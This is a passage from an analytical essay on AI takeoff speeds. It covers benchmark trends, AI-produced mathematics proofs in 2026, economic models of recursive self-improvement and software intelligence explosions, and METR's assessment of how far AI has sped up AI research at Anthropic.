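Over nearly the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

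These figures are consistent because of how people design tests. Epoch jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, assuming that scores follow an S-curve as ability passes difficulty. Designers make tests slightly too hard for current models, so scores on a new test start at the flat bottom of the curve. Scores then climb the steep part as models improve, and once they reach the top, researchers lose interest and write a harder test. Steady improvement therefore looks like a series of sudden rises to anyone who follows the tests one at a time.

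The rise on ARC-AGI-3 can't count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, because the test is a few months old and has no earlier trend to break. Part of the rise may also come from the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

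The index is good evidence that general ability has not jumped, but poor evidence about any particular skill. A leap in one narrow ability can be too small to notice in an average, and the index doesn't cover abilities that none of its tests measure.

### A forecast about the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found few predictions they disagreed on enough for the outcome to be informative. One was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

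In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted their views equally should afterwards have trusted Yudkowsky's about twice as much. That is a modest shift, and both men had thought the event unlikely.

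The result also fits Christiano's picture of progress, although he underestimated its speed. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold in that year's contest, so a slightly worse version had come first and there was no obvious jump.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The hardest recent case for the gradual view to explain is research mathematics a year later, where AI was already improving. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. On 1 September, the investor Lisha Li published a conversation with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, in which they discussed an AI's unaided solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős (Li and Litt, 2026). Litt found the solution impressive. He thought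 models could grind through calculations and combine known techniques, but still struggled with intuition, building theories and choosing the right questions.

One week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether smooth motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents, running on a model that OpenAI had begun training on 28 August, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical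 step.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. They came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.

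Outsiders have checked some of these claims much more thoroughly than others. The Riemann proof is the most secure. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it one day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several separate programs checked the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

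Human understanding of the proof lags behind. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge concedes he is not yet expert in. To qualify for the prize, a solution must be published, two more years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay institute's president told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

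OpenAI's September proof has also passed a Lean check, which gives mathematicians confidence in it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But OpenAI ran the check itself, and no outsider had verified the result when it was announced, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The November claim about the same equations has even less support. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

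Only some of the October manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

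Even if many of the remaining manuscripts turn out to be wrong, mathematicians got far more from AI in these three months than in any earlier period. In a public lecture in Toronto, Christiano argued that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit (2026). By AI Impacts' measure, that would be a jump of ten years in a month, but his claim is an informal judgement and no one has measured the progress.

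It is harder to tell whether ability jumped. OpenAI describes a "step change" in its internal model, but outsiders could not test the model because OpenAI had not released it. Several things could have made smooth progress look sudden. One is the amount of effort. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work on one problem. Another is the backlog of open problems that mathematicians had accumulated over centuries. When a system passes a certain level of ability, it can solve every problem below that level at once, so the number of new results jumps, then falls when the easier problems run out.

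Checking adds a third. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and software can recognise a correct proof, then m independent attempts produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

With 10,000 attempts, a system that succeeds once in a million tries has a 1 percent chance of solving the problem. A system that succeeds once in ten thousand tries has a 63 percent chance, and one that succeeds once in a thousand is almost certain to solve it. These figures are only illustrative because they assume independent attempts, while real agents share ideas and repeat one another's mistakes. But the same effect can take a field with reliable checking from no results to many while the underlying model is still wrong nearly every time.

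The autumn's events supported the crowded-field argument fairly well, because the whole field advanced abruptly and no one company was far ahead. OpenAI's agents solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had already solved a closely related one, and OpenAI acknowledged their priority.

### Would AI research go the same way?

Mathematics matters to takeoff mainly because AI research may resemble it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current systems solve open problems through great persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that much progress in AI comes from the same kind of work. He says that wherever people can check answers and let a system practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is checkable in this way.

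Christiano drew the same comparison in his lecture. According to BetaKit, he called the mathematics surge "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He regards machine learning as "messier" than mathematics and more dependent on scarce computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. His warning is consistent with his position as the leading gradualist, because he always expected one field to provide a warning before the others followed.

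The messiness of AI research could matter a great deal. Lean can check a proof in hours, and a proof that passes will always be correct. A new training method may need weeks of testing on expensive chips to show whether it works, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training for the benchmark, whereas fooling several independent proof checkers is very hard. Patel's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research with quick, cheap tests, such as making code run faster, and weakest for deciding which large experiment is worth running, which is close to what Litt thought models lacked in mathematics.

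Hanson doubts that such skills carry over to most other work. The question, which he says he first met in 1984, is whether an AI that is superb in a few areas learns everything else more easily, or whether developers must put great effort into each area separately. He argues that a country might do quite well by choosing people for important jobs by their mathematics results, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things too. But no country could get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world wants so little of it. He bets that clever people learn well because they have better brain hardware, not because they have a small set of general tricks that an AI could pick up from mathematics. He thinks AI has recently improved at mathematics and coding because answers in those fields are easy to check, and he sees little sign of similar gains in most other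 jobs.

That last observation is weaker than it looks, because AI could already have an ability that slow organisations have not yet put to use. Even if Hanson's argument is right, it does not rule out the event that Patel describes, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding, the two areas where Hanson concedes that AI has gained most. He questions the reports of faster progress inside Anthropic, but his main claim is that even runaway improvement in those two skills would take decades to spread through the economy. He and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about the chimpanzee comparison. If a small change to a mind can open up many fields at once, a model that leaps ahead in mathematics should soon do the same in subjects where machines cannot check its answers, such as running a business or planning a laboratory experiment. If Hanson is right, the model will have to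 learn those subjects one at a time.

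## How AI research could speed itself up, and what could stop it

AI research consists mostly of reading, thinking, writing code and running experiments, and AI systems already do some of this work at the companies that build them. A better system can do more of it, so an even better system arrives sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Many of their models cover a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating progress while the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a company can start using a better algorithm soon after someone finds it.

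### One turn of the loop

A company might run AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If one of these researchers finds a way to halve the computation that each piece of research takes, the company can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, and all of them can start looking for the next improvement.

Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because some duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and they can't make those gains again. The loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more research than the next one requires.

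Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI does per unit of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.6, it raises the rate by only 52 percent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

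g = δR^λ A^(−β).

If β is 1, the same research effort produces half as much percentage growth each time the software becomes twice as good.

While people do the research, R grows as companies hire. Growth in A is steady when the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β, and A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β.

Once AI does all the research on fixed compute, R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and collecting the constants into k gives

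g = kA^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than one.

The table shows ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, with β = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
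|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| **1** | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| **0.7** | 1.23 times | 39 months | 182 months |

At 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes longer than all ten do at 1.2. If nothing limited the doublings at 1.2, infinitely many would occur within 46 months.

The example slightly exaggerates the upper case. With β at 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, but modellers usually set λ no higher than 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, r is still 1.2 and the ten doublings take 38 months. With λ at 0.3, they take 52 months at r = 1.2 and 93 months at r = 0.7. So r determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply, and if r is slightly above 1, people might barely notice the acceleration for years.

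### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Davidson applied this type of equation to both software and hardware. His model tracks effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms, better chips and more spending all raise it. He guessed that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 percent of them. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, closing that gap takes nearly six years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, which he thought possible, it takes two.

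Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. It counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The model therefore measures capability takeoff. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, it would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 on a conservative estimate and 1.8 on a less conservative one. In his simulations, automation shortened the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

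These were his probabilities for the time from 20 to 100 percent, provided that AI reaches 100 percent by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if the training requirement is 100,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 10% | n/a | n/a |
| **1 year** | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **3 years** | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| **10 years** | 80% | 70% | 90% |

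Takeoff looks slower when Davidson counts only AI research tasks because the measured period then starts earlier, before AI has done much to speed up research. He warned that his numbers were not robust, and the last column shows how much they depend on a training requirement that nobody knew.

Two years later, he and Daniel Eth asked what would happen if AI automated all AI research and nobody added hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, they argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

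Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the size of the explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but their median guess is that software progress becomes only eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. One reason for the difference is that the supply of compute for experiments is fixed. In their simplest formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, for a combined speedup of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers suggested a speedup of between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

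For progress after that first boost, they use a median r of 1.2, which comes from a chain of adjustments to a single measurement:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| **Starting point:** training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| **Up:** efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| **Up:** improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| **Down:** compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
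| **Down:** no larger hardware, so no easy gains at new scales | 1.7 |
| **Down:** returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which is sensible because so much of this chain of adjustments relies on judgement. For example, if more efficient training did not also produce more capable models, the other adjustments would bring r below one.

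They also had to guess how far software can improve. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ computing operations. If the AI that automates research takes 10²⁸ to train, software could improve 10,000-fold before it learns as efficiently as a person. It could then become more efficient still, so they allow for a total improvement of 6 to 16 powers of ten. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

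Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress from hardware and software together. Since they attribute half of that progress to software, three years of it equals six years of software progress at the recent rate. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Replying to a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of them accepted that their uncertainty about the limits of software should be much wider, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

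Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method for the 2025 takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. As Davidson and Houlden summarise the forecast, its median estimate is eight months from an AI that codes better than any human to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another five months to superintelligence in every cognitive field. In the forecast, AI research goes five times as fast with the superhuman coder and 417 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher.

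Davidson and Houlden roughly convert those thirteen months into ten years of ordinary progress. Their model gives about a 20 percent chance of anything faster, so that middle forecast is near the aggressive end of theirs. Part of the gap may come from assumptions about compute. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 percent. In the formula that gave Davidson and Houlden a speed-up of 15, the same cut slows progress by 68 percent. The less a cut in compute would slow research, the more extra AI researchers should be able to achieve with the compute they have.

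### Each cycle takes time

Developers have to design an AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with its successor. The research equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of each cycle of improvement the generation time. It ranges from seconds for the software around a model, through months for a better training run, to decades for a new way of making chips.

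Ord shows that progress can become infinite on a finite date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date, which requires the length of the cycles to shrink toward zero quickly enough. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. AI researchers running on computers twice as fast finish the next doubling in half the time, so if the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years. But if the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and progress never becomes infinite. The gains from each cycle matter much less, and can even shrink, as long as their sum has no upper bound.

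The more practical result is that a minimum cycle time can stop progress from accelerating. In the earlier example with returns of 1.2, suppose each doubling is one cycle and no cycle can take less than two months. The first eight doublings take 31 months, as before. After that, AI improves at a constant rate of 64-fold a year. By month 46, when the equation without this limit reaches infinity, AI has doubled fifteen times and is about 33,000 times better than at the start.

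Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the research cycle. Growth might then settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, with a constant doubling time, and finally level off near some limit. He adds that progress can be dangerously fast without this acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and that speed-up never grew, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

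Ord is also sceptical of attempts to detect an explosion by measuring r. Values above one are some evidence of one, but r can change later, and near the threshold a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for their main training runs.

### Chips, training runs and people

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the inputs that could run short. One is human labour, if AI can do only part of the research. The other is compute, which is needed for experiments, for training new models and for running the AI researchers. In a software explosion, these three uses compete for the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

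Training is an obstacle because a new model can't help with research until it is ready, and the main run may take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so developers could keep shortening both. But if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, not both in full. Davidson and Houlden simulated a version in which developers use part of their software progress to speed up training, and their broad conclusion did not change. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, which avoids the longest wait.

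Experiments are harder to do without, because even a brilliant researcher often has to test an idea to learn whether it works. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above one, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits total research output, and at zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows what 900 times as much research labour would achieve on fixed compute, assuming labour and compute matter equally at the start.

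| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| **2.58** | about 300-fold |
| **1** | 30-fold |
| **0.5** | twofold |
| **0** | none |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it at 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but at −0.10 when they counted only how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the most advanced models. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the second estimate has a standard error of 0.18, so it is consistent with zero.

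The two answers differ because advanced models have grown so much. Suppose a company's research compute grows a thousandfold while its staff grows tenfold. Total compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold, so the company seems to have replaced people with cheaper chips. But if its largest models have also grown a thousandfold, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Compute then no longer looks cheap or plentiful, and there is no sign that it has replaced researchers.

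Total compute is the better measure if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model. Large numbers of AI researchers could then run many small tests and choose carefully which ideas to try at full scale. If important effects appear only in the largest models, the estimate near zero is closer to the truth and a software explosion would stall early. But efficiency has kept improving quickly even though, as Davidson and Houlden point out, growing compute has not increased the number of full-scale experiments companies can run. If those experiments were the only limit on research, software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

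The real elasticity probably varies across AI research, and experiments probably matter less for improvements made after the main training run. Whitfill and Wu describe their result as a first estimate from limited data and plan randomised trials to get a better one.

### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the research equation measures research effort on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He also finds it implausible that enough copies of a limited AI can replace a more capable one.

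He therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If an AI learns to write better code, that counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as the same as doing more of it. The tasks can't easily replace one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.61 in his main estimate), so those that only people can do hold back the rest, much as slow tasks can hold back an economy.

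Efficiency can't produce an explosion alone. Even if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited, research output could exceed what the human researchers produce by themselves by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human level when AI can do half of the tasks, 370 times when it can do 90 percent, and 130,000 times when it can do 99 percent. If capability stops at 90 percent, research can never get past 370, however efficient AI becomes.

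Gains in capability also can't keep research from slowing down without gains in efficiency. When AI learns to do a new research task and the company's compute is fixed, the company has to take chips away from the tasks AI was already doing. This spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce that never grows makes slower and slower progress.

An explosion therefore requires both kinds of returns to exceed one:

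efficiency returns = λη/β,

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, η is the percentage rise in efficiency and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. The lower of the two determines how the process behaves in the long run.

Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but Tadepalli shows that both returns can be calculated from growth rates. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that AI's efficiency on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

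Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The 50 percent horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, he fits a curve to the times that skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. He infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and excludes the rest, which came from additional compute, because compute would not grow in a software explosion. After adjusting for how strongly tasks depend on one another, he estimates capability returns of 3.45.

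That figure depends on how well a few long tasks represent research. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 if long tasks make up as much of the work as Tadepalli's most pessimistic value implies, and to about the same level if tasks can't replace one another at all. If both conditions held, returns would fall to 0.54, which is too low for an explosion.

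To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, choosing each input at random from a plausible range.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency returns** | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| **Capability returns** | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| **Lower of the two** | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Capability alone fell short in 7 percent, and both fell short in the remaining 7 percent. The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

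His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

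Unfortunately, the sources disagree most about this rate. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half of the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others:

| Evidence | Growth rate of efficiency | Efficiency returns it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| **Falling prices of running openly available models** | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| **Compute needed to train language models** | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| **Compute needed to train image classifiers** | 0.92 | 1.07 |
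| **Language-model gains that do not depend on scale** | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last estimate is so low because it excludes improvements that become more valuable as models get larger. Such improvements account for about 2,700-fold of a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which leaves 2.6-fold. This estimate may deserve more than a one-sixth weight, because compute stays fixed in a software explosion and developers could no longer gain efficiency by applying known methods at ever larger scales. Davidson and Houlden reduced their own estimate of r for a similar reason. But this estimate concerns training, while Tadepalli's model is based on the efficiency of running a trained system. Only the price data measure that directly, and they cover a few models over about a year and a half.

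Other estimates of the returns to software research are inconclusive too. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson. Most are above one, but his model no longer produces an explosion if the main estimate of efficiency returns is lowered by about 6 percent.

Tadepalli also leaves out two of the brakes, shortages of compute for training and for experiments. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, though he calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate is right, an explosion could fail even if both of his conditions hold.

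Other simplifications may make an explosion look less likely than it is. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that one task, whereas in *AI 2027* superhuman research judgement is one of the main causes of the explosion. Tadepalli also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so his model can't describe the fully automated research that Davidson and Houlden start from.

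## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before AI tools began writing much of it. AI research has not become eight times as fast, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. Any forecast of a software intelligence explosion has to start from how much faster research has become, and the public evidence on that was poor until autumn 2026.

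### From more code to more progress

Suppose a researcher spends a share f of her time on coding, and AI makes the coding s times as fast. Her total output rises by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of her time, her output at most doubles, even if the coding becomes instant.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding eight times as fast | Instant coding |
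|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| **50%** | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| **80%** | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

The formula assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people write more code when it takes less effort, including tests and small tools they would once have skipped.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good as before and no wordier, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally to research, and researchers keep dividing their time evenly between them, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is the argument's weak point,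 and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Some of the gain in output per researcher is also lost before it becomes faster progress, because the company has no more chips for experiments than before. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour. Doubling each researcher's output would then make progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a fourfold gain in output.

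Anthropic's staff were reporting that its Mythos model made them four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research said that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely, but said that anyone who believed it should expect powerful AI much sooner.

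### People misjudge their own speed-up

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The tools slowed them down by about 20 percent, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

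The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but concluded that the data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, the experiment probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could no longer time tasks accurately when a developer ran several agents at once.

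METR then resorted to a survey, published in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and had tripled their speed. Respondents put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial in which developers had slowed down. The trial and the survey covered different people doing different work, but the comparison gives some reason to think that respondents remember their gains as larger than they were.

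The same difficulty affected Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the company's models could not automate research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating all of it. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

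### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to their summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog thezvi, Anthropic gave them access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code counts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews.

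METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also wrote that the models gained about as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

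*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic had published its own estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| **System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September** | at least 1.5 |
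| **System card for Claude Haiku 5.5** | 1.7 |
| **METR, Anthropic's index with its newest models** | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| **METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks** | 1.1–2.9 |
| **METR, other companies' models included** | 1.4 |
| **METR's overall judgement** | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the noise within one method. METR's overall judgement also accounts for the choice of method, so its range of 1.3 to 3 better reflects the uncertainty in the result. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with that range.

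METR concedes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If so, part of its later acceleration was catching up with its rivals, and the lower figure of 1.4 may be the better guide to the speed of the whole field. But METR had inside access only to Anthropic, so the comparison may miss recent gains in other companies' unreleased models.

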